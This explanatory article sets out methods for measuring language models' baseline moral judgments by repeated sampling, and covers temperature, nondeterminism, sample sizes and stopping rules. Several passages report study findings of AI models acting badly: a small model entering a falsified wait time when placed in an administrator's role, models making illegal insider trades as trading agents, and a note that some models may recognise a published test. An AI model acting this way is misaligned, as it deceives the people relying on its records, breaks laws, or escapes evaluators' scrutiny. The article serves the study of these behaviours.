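# Neutral baseline moral judgments in language models: repeated sampling, response probabilities and comparison with human judgments

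## What a baseline moral judgment is

A language model's baseline moral judgment on a dilemma is the pattern of verdicts it gives when asked about it many times, in a prompt meant to favour no answer, with nothing carried over between requests. The question is repeated because a model can answer it differently each time. Researchers measure the baseline, then change the wording, change the user's stated opinion or add an argument, and see how far the verdicts move. They also compare the baseline with the verdicts of a group of people.

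### One answer is one draw

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats with the longer text until the response is complete. A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

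If a model happens to sample "No" as the first word of a response, the sentences after it will tend to defend "No", even if "Yes" was nearly as probable. A reader who sees only that response cannot tell whether the verdict was nearly certain or could easily have been different.

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it is acceptable to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school. The researcher sends the question 20 times, each time as a fresh request, and the model answers "acceptable" 17 times and "unacceptable" 3 times. When 32 people answer the same question, 19 of them say "acceptable". These numbers are invented. The text of the question is the scenario, each of the model's 20 responses is a sample, and "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are the two verdicts.

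### Answer, probability, mode and stance

The single answer is what an ordinary user sees. The response probability is the chance that a fresh sample falls under a given verdict while the prompt and settings stay fixed. Many different texts can carry the same verdict ("Yes, that's fine", "He has no duty to pay"), so the definition has to add them up. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, did this formally under the name "action likelihood":

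P(v | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over every response s that amounts to verdict v,

where x is the scenario as the prompt words it. Nobody can list every possible response, so they estimated the sum by sampling: send the prompt M times, sort each response under a verdict, and take the share. For the brother's tuition the estimate is 17/20, or 0.85. If that is also the true value, someone who asks once has a 15% chance of coming away with the verdict the model seldom gives.

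The modal judgment is the verdict with the highest response probability, and the natural estimate of it is the most frequent verdict among the samples, here "acceptable". It is a convenient summary, but it omits how often the model gives that verdict, so 11 out of 20 and 20 out of 20 give the same modal judgment. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models abandon a correct answer because a user objects, and took 20 samples per question to avoid this problem. If a model abandons its answer in 20% of draws, its most likely response is still to keep it, so a test that uses only the most likely response gives a rate of zero.

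The share of answers that differ from the mode varies by question. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, put each question to 19 model configurations ten times per condition, with answers on five- or seven-point scales. The most common answer accounted for a median of 63% to 84% of trials, depending on the question. This is well above chance, but it leaves a median of 16% to 37% of answers elsewhere on the scale.

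Stance is the hardest of the four to determine. A response probability applies to one exact wording, but people usually want to know how the model leans on the dilemma, however it is phrased. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the probability of a response amounting to "acceptable" is 0.85 for "Is it acceptable to refuse?", 0.70 for "Is it wrong to refuse?", and 0.40 for the first wording with the two answer options in reverse order. The modal judgment is "acceptable" in the first two cases and "unacceptable" in the third. The average, 0.65, is an estimate of the stance, which is the leaning that remains once the effects of wording, order and labels have averaged out.

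Scherrer and colleagues call this the "marginal action likelihood". They built six forms of each question from three templates and two orders of the options, and weighted the forms equally. They point out that there is no natural distribution over the ways a person might ask, so the equal weighting is a choice. A different weighting can give a different stance. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses the same method, with 10 samples for each of six forms, or 60 per scenario.

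The distinction between a model's leaning and its modal answer matters in practice, because rewording a dilemma can change the modal answer more than the leaning. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, reworded a random fifth of their 78 dilemmas in two further ways and asked models to answer on a seven-point scale. The modal answer stayed the same across all three wordings in only 50% to 75% of the dilemmas. But the order of the dilemmas, ranked from the strongest leaning towards one option to the strongest leaning towards the other, barely changed (rank correlations of at least 0.87). The seven-point scale exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because a shift of one point counts as a change in the modal answer.

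However, averaging over wordings can hide how much a model's answers depend on the wording. An average of 0.5 can come from a model that is split under every wording, or from one that always says "acceptable" under one wording and never under another. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found a similar problem on a larger scale. They had five models repeatedly choose which of two moral violations was worse, then averaged the choice probabilities over six levels of severity and both orders of presentation. Four of the five models produced clear and very similar averaged rankings of moral principles, but for three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets of choices. The study pooled different scenarios as well as different orders, which vary much more than rewordings of a single dilemma, but averages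 over rewordings should also be reported with the separate results.

### What a baseline is for

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether an argument can change a model's judgment about the brother's tuition. She asks once, adds the argument, and asks again. If the argument has no effect and the response probability stays at 0.85, the two answers will still differ with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or about one time in four. Without repeated samples, she can't distinguish this random variation from persuasion. Studies of flattery and framing have the same problem.

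Several research groups have measured the noise floor, which is how much results change when a test is repeated with nothing altered. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) added short cues, such as a sentence giving the user's own preference, to questions from three benchmarks. The cues moved the rate at which models chose an option by 15.0, 17.7 and 12.3 percentage points on average. When they ran every baseline a second time with no cue, the rates moved by 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points, so chance can't account for the much larger shifts with cues.

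Other effects look much smaller when compared with their noise floor. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took the most frequent verdict of three runs as each model's baseline and then edited the dilemmas. Trivial edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, flipped 7.5% of verdicts (a flip is a change of verdict between two conditions on the same scenario). Most of that 7.5% is probably ordinary variation, because the models' verdicts varied between runs on 4% to 13% of the unedited dilemmas. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%, which is well above that range.

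A baseline measured with a single wording can also mislead. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier study of the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one person to his death would save several others. Under the original prompt, models that reason before answering differed little from models that don't. The difference was ten times as large under other wordings that described the scenario, where the reasoning models gave the utilitarian answer (push) in 43% to 71% of responses and the others never did.

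The second use of a baseline is to compare the model with people. Someone who asks the model once about the brother's tuition and gets "acceptable" may report that it agrees with the human majority, but another sample could have led them to report that it disagrees. Either report would compare a single response with the judgments of 32 people. It is better to compare the two distributions. The model answers "acceptable" with probability 0.85, while 19 of the 32 people, or about 0.59, gave that answer.

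### What a baseline does not claim

A stable verdict isn't evidence of a belief. Wasson and colleagues argue that developers train most language models to predict a probable next token, and that nothing in this objective requires a model to weigh the values at stake. They separate moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them because of the morally relevant considerations), and they tested one requirement for competence. If a model ranks violations by how wrong they are, it shouldn't judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. The models' majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of 60 sets, but swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Even passing the test wouldn't have proved competence, because a process with no moral content can also produce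 orderly choices. Scherrer and colleagues, who use the term "moral beliefs" in their title, add that surveys of self-reported traits or opinions presuppose a respondent with agency, and whether language models have any is still disputed.

A baseline also doesn't show that the verdict is right. If a model gives a verdict in 17 of 20 samples, that is a fact about the model, just as a verdict given by 19 of 32 people is a fact about those people. Wang and Koch chose their dilemmas because each option is defensible on some value, so there is no answer key.

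A model that calls an action wrong may still take it. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) wrote scenarios in two versions, one asking what a third person should do and one placing the model in that person's role. In one scenario, Dana, a hospital administrator, can record the true average emergency wait of 38 minutes or enter 29 and save three jobs, including her own. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently picked the honest entry when asked what Dana should do. When placed in Dana's role, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

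Across the scenarios that passed the study's screen, that model took the action it had judged wrong about 19% of the time, compared with 10% when the scenario contained no pressure to do so. The screen selected scenarios partly on the model's own actions, so the 19% is not a general estimate of how often this happens. Three of the five models compared showed no detectable gap. The models also "acted" only by choosing a lettered option, not by carrying out the action. Even so, a baseline measured by asking what is acceptable can't replace a measurement of conduct.

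### Judging, predicting and deciding

A model can be asked what is right in a dilemma, what people would say, or what it would do. These questions are easy to confuse, but the first calls for a judgment, the second for a prediction about others, and the third for a decision. In the case of the brother's tuition, a model could answer "acceptable" to the first question, predict that most people would say "unacceptable", and state that it would pay, without contradicting itself.

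*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models a version of all three questions. In each scenario, someone witnesses a crime (assault, fraud or burglary) at one of four levels of severity, and the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Each prompt ends with "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" or "Do you report it in that situation?", and the models were asked to answer yes or no and give a reason. With several phrasings of each crime and each relationship, there were 432 prompts per question and 1,296 in all.

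The answers to the first and third questions favoured reporting more than 90% of the time on average. For the second, the figure was around 50%, and it fell as the relationship between the culprit and the witness became closer. When the burglar was a best friend, the model o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that people don't report, giving loyalty as the reason. Using the "people" question as a neutral way to measure a model's own verdict would therefore have produced a very different baseline.

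The middle question asks what people do, which can differ from what they would say is right. Many people would say reporting is right but not report a brother. The study's own check against humans mixes the two, because four annotators marked whether the case in each of 80 scenarios should be reported, and the study compared their marks with the models' predictions of what people do. It is also unclear how often each prompt was sampled, since the main text describes three runs and an appendix describes one. A gap of 40 points over hundreds of prompts is far too large for that to matter, but even three answers are too few to give a usable baseline for any single scenario.

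Researchers compare a model's judgments with human judgments from several kinds of sources, including psychology experiments and collections of written responses to set dilemmas. For everyday conflicts, they often use r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict from their own life and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with one of five labels. The photographer Marc Beaulac started the forum in 2013, and by August 2026 it had 24.5 million members.

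| Label | Stands for | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the asshole | The narrator |
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other party |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Both |
| NAH | No assholes here | Nobody |
| INFO | More information needed | No verdict yet |

These labels are more detailed than "acceptable" and "unacceptable". A reader who sides with the narrator would choose NTA if the brother demanded the money as his due, but might choose NAH if he only hoped for it. Both labels mean that refusing was acceptable, and the 19 people in the example could have chosen any mixture of the two. YTA and ESH both mean that the narrator was in the wrong, and INFO fits neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable".

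van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the same two-way split to see whether a flip reverses the narrator's blame, and they have some evidence that it is the more dependable reading. Two people sorted a sample of models' free-form advice into the five categories and agreed on 66.1% of it. On the simpler matter of whether the advice put any blame on the narrator, they agreed on 88.7%.

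## Response probabilities and the settings that shape them

The figure of 0.85 for the brother's tuition applies to one wording of the question, sent to one model under one set of conditions. The notation P(v | x) includes only the verdict and the wording, so a fuller version is P(v | x, g), where g stands for the generation settings that the researcher holds fixed between samples: the model version, the temperature, whether the model reasons before answering, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) and the length limit. Omitting g is a problem only when researchers compare models measured under different settings, which they often do.

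### What temperature does to a verdict

The probabilities from which a model draws each token start out as scores, called logits. The softmax function converts them:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the scaled logits, so the most likely token gets a larger share of the probability.

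Suppose the model must answer in one word, and only "acceptable" and "unacceptable" have any real chance. If the logit for "acceptable" is higher by 1, its probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−1/T)), where T is the temperature. At temperature 1, that gives 73%. At 0.4, dividing the gap by the temperature raises it to 2.5, which gives 92%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability approaches 100%. Temperature 0 would require dividing by zero, so software handles it by always choosing the highest-scoring token.

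| Temperature | Logit gap 0.2 | Logit gap 1 | Logit gap 1.73 (the tuition example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 73% | 85% |
| 0.7 | 57% | 81% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 62% | 92% | 99% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At low temperatures, a near-tie and a clear preference give the same result, as in the bottom row. Even at a temperature of 0.4, about three in four sets of 20 samples on the tuition question would be all "acceptable", and in those cases a researcher would have no sign that the model ever gives the other verdict.

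Two related settings, top-p and top-k, remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. If top-p is 0.8 and "acceptable" has a probability of 0.85, it reaches the threshold by itself, so "unacceptable" is removed and the response probability of "acceptable" becomes 1.

### Reading the probability or counting answers

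Researchers can measure a response probability in two ways. If the provider returns the model's token probabilities, they can read them at the position where the answer appears. Otherwise, they have to send the question many times and count how often each answer occurs.

Wang and Koch used both token probabilities and repeated sampling in one study. For seven of their eight models, they read the probabilities of the digits 1 to 7 as the first token of the answer, then rescaled them to add up to 1. Two of the providers return only the five most probable tokens, so some digits could be missing. Wang and Koch counted missing digits as zero, after checking that the returned tokens covered more than 99% of the probability on digits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 exposes no token probabilities, so for that model they drew 20 samples per dilemma at temperature 1.

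Reading probabilities directly takes fewer requests than sampling and gives finer estimates. One request can show that a verdict has a probability of 0.02, whereas 20 samples would miss that verdict about two times in three. But this only works if the verdict appears at a known position in the response. If a model opens with "It depends" or "I think", its first token contains no verdict. Capitalization and synonyms can also split a verdict's probability among several tokens, which then have to be added together.

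If a single token carries the verdict, its probability should match how often the model gives that verdict in repeated sampling. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested this on two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) by comparing the probabilities at the answer position with the frequencies of answers sampled at temperature 1. The paper reports an effective readout temperature, the temperature at which the token probabilities would reproduce the observed frequencies, which should be 1. It was 1.00 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, with a 95% interval of 0.98 to 1.02, and 0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B, so Qwen's sampled answers were slightly more lopsided than its token probabilities implied. At 0.90, a token probability of 0.85 would correspond to a frequency of about 0.87, a difference few studies would be able to detect.

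### When the reasons come first

The agreement breaks down when the model writes its reasons before its verdict. The verdict then depends on which reasons the model happened to write, and the response probability is a sum over every reasoning text r it could have produced:

P(v | x, g) = Σ_r P(r | x, g) × P(v | x, r, g)

Suppose that in 80% of responses on the tuition question the model reasons about a person's freedom to spend his own money, and then answers "acceptable" with probability 0.99. In the other 20% it reasons about family duty and answers "acceptable" with probability 0.29. The response probability is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.29 = 0.85. A researcher who lets the model reason once and then reads the probability of the answer token will see 0.99 or 0.29 rather than 0.85. If she sees 0.99, she may conclude that the model is nearly certain.

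Counting verdicts across full responses accounts for variation in the reasoning, because each response includes its own reasoning text, sampled with the right probability. With an open-weight model, researchers can also use a mixed method in which they sample many reasoning texts, read the verdict's probability after each, and average the probabilities. This uses more information than counting, but it requires the token probabilities after the reasoning, which are often unavailable for closed models. Without them, counting is usually the only method left.

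When a model reasons before it answers, temperature can change which verdict is most likely. It can't do this with a one-word answer, because dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps them in order. Suppose a model can start its reasoning in three ways. One start has probability 0.4 and always leads to "unacceptable". The other two have probability 0.3 each and always lead to "acceptable". At temperature 1, the model answers "acceptable" 60% of the time. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable start and so always answers "unacceptable". A single answer at temperature 0 therefore doesn't reliably give the modal judgment, at least for a model that reasons first.

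### What makes samples independent

Counting relies on the samples being independent, meaning that no response affects another, so each needs a fresh request. Asking 20 times in one conversation, or for 20 verdicts in one response, breaks this independence because the model's earlier verdicts become part of the text it is continuing. A chat product's memory feature can also carry material from one conversation to the next, and software that stores responses for reuse can return the same one 20 times.

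Huang sent 1.35 million fresh requests directly to the providers' APIs. Each was a single turn with no tools and no system prompt, except for one line about the answer format for the two Gemini models. Many researchers find it easier to use a company's command-line program, and Huang intercepted what such programs send. By default, Anthropic's program added a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering, along with 30 tool descriptions. OpenAI's added a 21,335-character agent prompt. Optional settings reduced the extra text but couldn't remove all of it.

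Requests with the same hidden text can still be independent, but they measure a response probability under a prompt the researcher didn't write. The effect depends on the model. On a scale from −1 to 1, moral ratings collected through a client program differed from those collected directly by an average of 0.34 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.06 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The samples must also come from the same distribution, but a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. Huang compared matched requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 from June and August 2026. At the low reasoning setting, the model's reasoning went from 279 characters to none. With reasoning off, one measure of sensitivity to option order roughly halved, while a measure of sensitivity to whether the question asked about approving or opposing stayed the same to three decimal places. Two dilemmas about a vet began to draw refusals.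 Huang couldn't tell what had changed. Anthropic's documentation describes the model identifier as a fixed snapshot, though it allows for small differences caused by the software that serves the model.

If a researcher collects ten samples in June and ten in August, she may be averaging two different models. Gathering all the samples for a scenario close together is safer. If a study must run for weeks, she can mix the order of the scenarios so that a change in the model doesn't look like a difference between scenarios, and she can repeat some early requests at the end. Answers can differ even when little has changed. When Huang sent identical prompts to Claude models two to four weeks apart, the answers matched 97.5% to 98.8% of the time, but for one GPT configuration they matched only 85.6% of the time after a matter of days.

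### Why temperature 0 doesn't fix the output

The same prompt often produces different text even when the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which should make the output identical every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding.

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Computing a logit involves an enormous number of additions, so a different order can shift it slightly.

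Thinking Machines attributes the changing order to the number of requests the server handles together. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the software splits its sums differently for small and large batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control, so the same prompt can get slightly different logits at different times. The usual explanation is that a graphics chip does many calculations in parallel and combines them in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines rejects this for the ordinary running of a language model. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on such a chip gives exactly the same result every time.

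Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. But a response of several hundred tokens has several hundred chances for a near-tie, and once one token differs, everything after it can differ too. Developers can write the software so that the order of addition stays the same at every batch size, though it then runs somewhat slower. Researchers can use this fix when they run a model on their own machines, but with a hosted model they depend on the company to do it.

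The variation that remains at temperature 0 is not a substitute for sampling. It reflects server load and near-ties in probability, so a verdict with probability 0.85 won't necessarily appear in 85% of such runs.

### How much repeated answers vary

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, both with reasoning on and with it off or at its minimum, and sampled each of the ten configurations three times per scenario. Depending on the configuration, the verdict varied across the three samples on 0 to 7 scenarios. The ethical theory the model named as its basis varied more, on 4 to 22 scenarios.

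Three samples are a weak test of whether a model's verdict is fixed. A model with a response probability of 0.85 gives the same verdict all three times in 62% of cases, so some of the scenarios that looked fixed may not be. The counts also don't show which models are more stable, because Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen ran at temperature 0 while Claude and GPT-5.5 ran at their providers' defaults.

Madur's main question was whether reasoning changes the verdict. The majority verdict from three samples in each mode differed between modes on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Chance could account for some of these differences. If a model's response probability were 0.85 in both modes, the two majorities would still differ about 11% of the time.

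Overall agreement between the models barely changed with reasoning. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, went from 0.78 to 0.79. But on the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Madur notes that this rise isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study. Some rise was also likely even if reasoning had no effect, because these scenarios were chosen for the models' disagreement.

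The study shows more convincingly that "reasoning on" means very different things at different companies. Madur chose light settings, and the average reasoning per response ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen. Even within one company, the setting can be a poor guide to how much a model reasons. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of requests, and that a budget of 8,000 tokens led to a median of seven.

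In a larger experiment, reported in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) varied the temperature. They gave seven models a scenario in which the model acts as a trading agent and can trade illegally on inside information. They ran each model 300 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 and counted the illegal trades.

| Model | Share of runs with an illegal trade |
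|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | About 0% at every temperature |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 59% to 76%, falling slightly as temperature rises |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at temperature 0, about 30% from 0.7 upward |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at temperature 0, 53.3% at 0.6, lower again above that |

Changing the temperature moved DeepSeek's result by 48 points. A safety test at temperature 0 would have shown an agent that rarely breaks the law, and the same test at 0.6 would have shown one that does so about half the time. These are actions in a role rather than verdicts on a question, so the size of the effect may not carry over to moral dilemmas. The effect did not appear in the three models at 0%, although Libert and colleagues point out that those models may have learned to recognize a published test.

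They also repeated whole sets of 300 runs six times at a fixed temperature. The rates differed by 3 to 10 points between repeats, and lowering the temperature didn't reduce these differences. Ordinary sampling error explains much of the spread, since six sets of 300 coin flips would typically span about seven points. But the spread persisted at temperature 0, where a deterministic model would choose the same action every time. Mistral's rate stayed between 59% and 76%, so even at temperature 0 its responses to hundreds of identical requests must have been split between the two actions. Rounding differences that build up over a long response could explain this, but the experiment didn't test for the cause.

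### Which temperature to use

Some providers have removed the temperature setting. According to *Day 0 Support*, a guide from the makers of LiteLLM, a tool for calling many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 don't support temperature, top-p or top-k. Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't accept them either, but the result of trying to set them depends on how a researcher accesses the model. TMS Software's *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model* quotes Anthropic's notice that any value other than the default returns an error. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, ignores the setting without warning and completes the request. A researcher using OpenRouter could therefore request temperature 0, receive samples at the default temperature, and unknowingly report the wrong one.

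Users can still choose the temperature for other models. Madur set it to 0 for Gemini 3 Flash, and for DeepSeek and Qwen through a hosting company. Huang explicitly set it to 1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and left the Claude and GPT models at their default, which was also 1. Huang notes that the interfaces for reasoning models reject any other value. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can set any temperature.

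Temperature 1 is the best choice for a baseline. It leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so response counts can be checked against token probabilities where those are available. Many closed models allow no other value, so they can be compared with other models only at temperature 1. Temperature 0 discards the response probabilities that a baseline is meant to measure, and it doesn't make results reproducible, which is the reason given for using it. It also affects comparisons with people, because a model that gives an answer 85% of the time at temperature 1 may give it 100% of the time at temperature 0, and so look further from a human split of 59%.

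Provider defaults can be a reasonable choice because they are closer to what users actually get, and a researcher who wants to know how a particular product behaves should copy that product's settings. Libert and colleagues ran their main experiments at 0.7 for roughly this reason. But defaults can differ between companies and change without notice, so researchers should report the number instead of just writing "default".

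How mixed a model's verdicts are depends partly on the model, so using temperature 1 everywhere doesn't remove all differences between models. Huang asked models to rate the two courses of action in each dilemma separately, then looked at how sharply their yes-or-no verdicts switched as the ratings moved from favouring one course to favouring the other. At temperature 1, some configurations switched almost at once, while others gave mixed verdicts over a wide range. Turning reasoning on roughly halved that range in the two open-weight models. Where the interface allows it, repeating a few scenarios at a second temperature shows how much the results depend on temperature.

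### What a report has to state

Another researcher can only repeat a measurement, or compare it with her own, if the report gives the following.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact identifier, the service that ran it, first and last dates of collection |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p and top-k, or the fact that the interface fixes them |
| Reasoning | The mode requested and the number of reasoning tokens produced |
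| Surrounding text | System prompt, tools, and anything the client software adds |
| Length | The limit, and how many responses reached it |
| Requests | Number per scenario, and whether each one was fresh |
| Missing verdicts | Number of refusals and unreadable responses, and how the analysis treated them |

The way a researcher counts refusals can change the result. Suppose the 20 responses about the brother's tuition had been 17 "acceptable", 1 "unacceptable" and 2 refusals. The response probability of "acceptable" is 17/20, or 0.85, if refusals count as a separate outcome, and 17/18, or 0.94, if the researcher drops them. Dropping refusals can also discard real answers. Huang's procedure flagged 121 responses from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as refusals, but 118 of them contained a real answer, in which the model declined to put a moral question on a numerical scale.

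## The modal judgment and how many samples it needs

The most frequent verdict among N samples is an estimate of the modal judgment. It can be wrong when N is small, because a verdict the model gives less often overall can appear most often in the samples.

### The chance that a majority is wrong

Suppose there are two verdicts, the model gives the likelier one with probability p, and N is odd. The majority is wrong when the likelier verdict turns up in fewer than half of the samples:

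P(wrong) = Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N−k), summed over k from 0 to (N − 1)/2,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N samples carry the likelier verdict. With p = 0.6 and three samples, the majority is wrong if two or three of them fall on the other verdict, which has probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

| True probability of the likelier verdict | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 15 | N = 101 |
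|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | 43% | 41% | 35% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 35% | 32% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 22% | 16% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 6% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If a model gives its modal judgment with probability 0.9, three samples are nearly enough to identify that judgment. If the probability is 0.6, taking five samples instead of one only lowers the error rate from 40% to 32%, and the most common answer in 15 samples is still not the modal judgment about one time in five.

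An even number of samples can produce a tie. If a coin toss settles ties, the chance of misidentifying the modal judgment is the same with 20 samples as with 19 (about 19% at p = 0.6). The twentieth sample still improves the estimate of the response probability.

### An interval for one scenario

To use the table, the researcher needs the true probability, which she doesn't know. For the brother's tuition, 17 of her 20 samples were "acceptable", and she needs the range of true probabilities that could plausibly have produced that result.

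The usual textbook interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem (the result that averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve). For 17 of 20 it runs from 0.69 to 1.01, although a share cannot exceed 1. For 20 of 20 it has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this interval on 80,000 simulated datasets and found that it contained the true value too rarely. Even with 100 data points, 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. They were writing about the number of questions in a benchmark, but the same arithmetic applies to repeated answers to one question.

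One of the two replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval:

(p̂ + z²/2N ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N),

where p̂ is the observed share and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It keeps every candidate probability under which the observed share would not be surprising, and it can't go outside the range from 0 to 1. For 17 of 20 it gives 0.64 to 0.95. The whole interval lies above 0.5, so "acceptable" is very probably the true modal judgment, but the response probability itself could be anything from a modest leaning to near certainty.

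The other replacement is Bayesian. If every response probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, then after 17 "acceptable" and 3 "unacceptable" responses the probability of "acceptable" follows a Beta(18, 4) distribution, where each parameter is a count plus one. Its central 95% also runs from 0.64 to 0.95. This posterior distribution is more convenient for the modal judgment because its area above 0.5 directly gives the probability that "acceptable" is the more likely verdict. That probability is 99.9% here, and would be 67% if 11 of the 20 responses were "acceptable".

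That figure depends on the starting assumption, or prior, especially when there are few samples. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026), a study of when to stop sampling, tried a prior that made lopsided answers likely, and under it a single answer was always enough to settle which judgment was modal. The uniform prior is safer for moral dilemmas, because researchers also want to find out whether the model's answers are lopsided.

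### Sampling more only where the lead is unclear

A fixed N wastes requests on easy scenarios and leaves close ones unresolved. Methods for avoiding this come mostly from work on accuracy in mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where taking the most frequent of several answers is called self-consistency. That work uses the modal answer as an estimate of the correct one, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *BARS* that a stopping rule will identify a wrong mode with the same confidence as a right one. This is less of a problem for a baseline, which is meant to measure the model's mode.

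Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, proposed a stopping rule based on the Beta posterior. Sampling stops once Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) has more than 95% of its area above 0.5, where v₁ and v₂ are the counts of the two most frequent answers so far. Counts of 8, 1 and 1 meet the threshold, at 98.9%, while 4, 4 and 2 fall far short of it. With two possible verdicts, the earliest stopping points are when the leading verdict has 4 of 4 samples, 6 of 7, 8 of 10 or 9 of 12. On the tuition question, the rule would stop after four samples about half the time and by the seventh about three-quarters of the time. Across 17 reasoning and coding datasets, it used 3.3 times fewer samples on average than drawing a fixed number, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%.

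However, the 95% threshold doesn't keep the error rate to 5%, because the researcher checks after every sample and stops as soon as the threshold is reached. If a model is split exactly evenly, this rule will still declare a leader within 20 samples 33% of the time. This hardly affects the overall score in benchmarks where most questions have a dominant answer, but moral dilemmas may have been chosen because they are close calls.

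A test that stays valid however often the researcher checks the results needs more evidence. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, built such a test from a betting score. For a verdict named in advance, the score is (1 + λ)^v₁ × (1 − λ)^v₂, where v₁ counts samples with that verdict, v₂ counts samples with its rival, and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the named verdict is no more likely than its rival, the score has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. With two verdicts, a researcher can keep a score for each and stop when either reaches 40. The chance of a false declaration is then at most 5%, even if the model is evenly split. With λ = 0.5, the tuition counts give 1.5¹⁷ × 0.5³, or about 123, which is well above 40. At the same λ, an unbroken run has to reach ten samples instead of four. The full method adds safeguards for answers that haven't appeared yet, which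 are needed only when the list of verdicts isn't fixed in advance.

No rule can make close scenarios cheap. Liu and colleagues use a bound on the error of a majority vote,

P(wrong) ≤ (K − 1) exp(−NΔ²/2),

where K is the number of possible verdicts and Δ is the gap between the probabilities of the top two. To get the bound down to 5% with two verdicts takes 13 samples at 0.85 against 0.15, 150 at 0.6 against 0.4, and 600 at 0.55 against 0.45. The bound is cautious (about 67 samples are really enough at 0.6), but the growth with 1/Δ² is unavoidable. Ota and colleagues proved that any procedure with a guaranteed error rate runs into it.

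So a rule also needs to allow for stopping without an answer. Liu and colleagues' procedure can return "infeasible within budget". In a test on grade-school mathematics problems, it used 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed eight per question, but it gave no answer to 18.8% of the questions. For a moral baseline, the equivalent label would be "no clear modal judgment in 100 samples", which is more informative than a verdict that would probably change if someone repeated the study.

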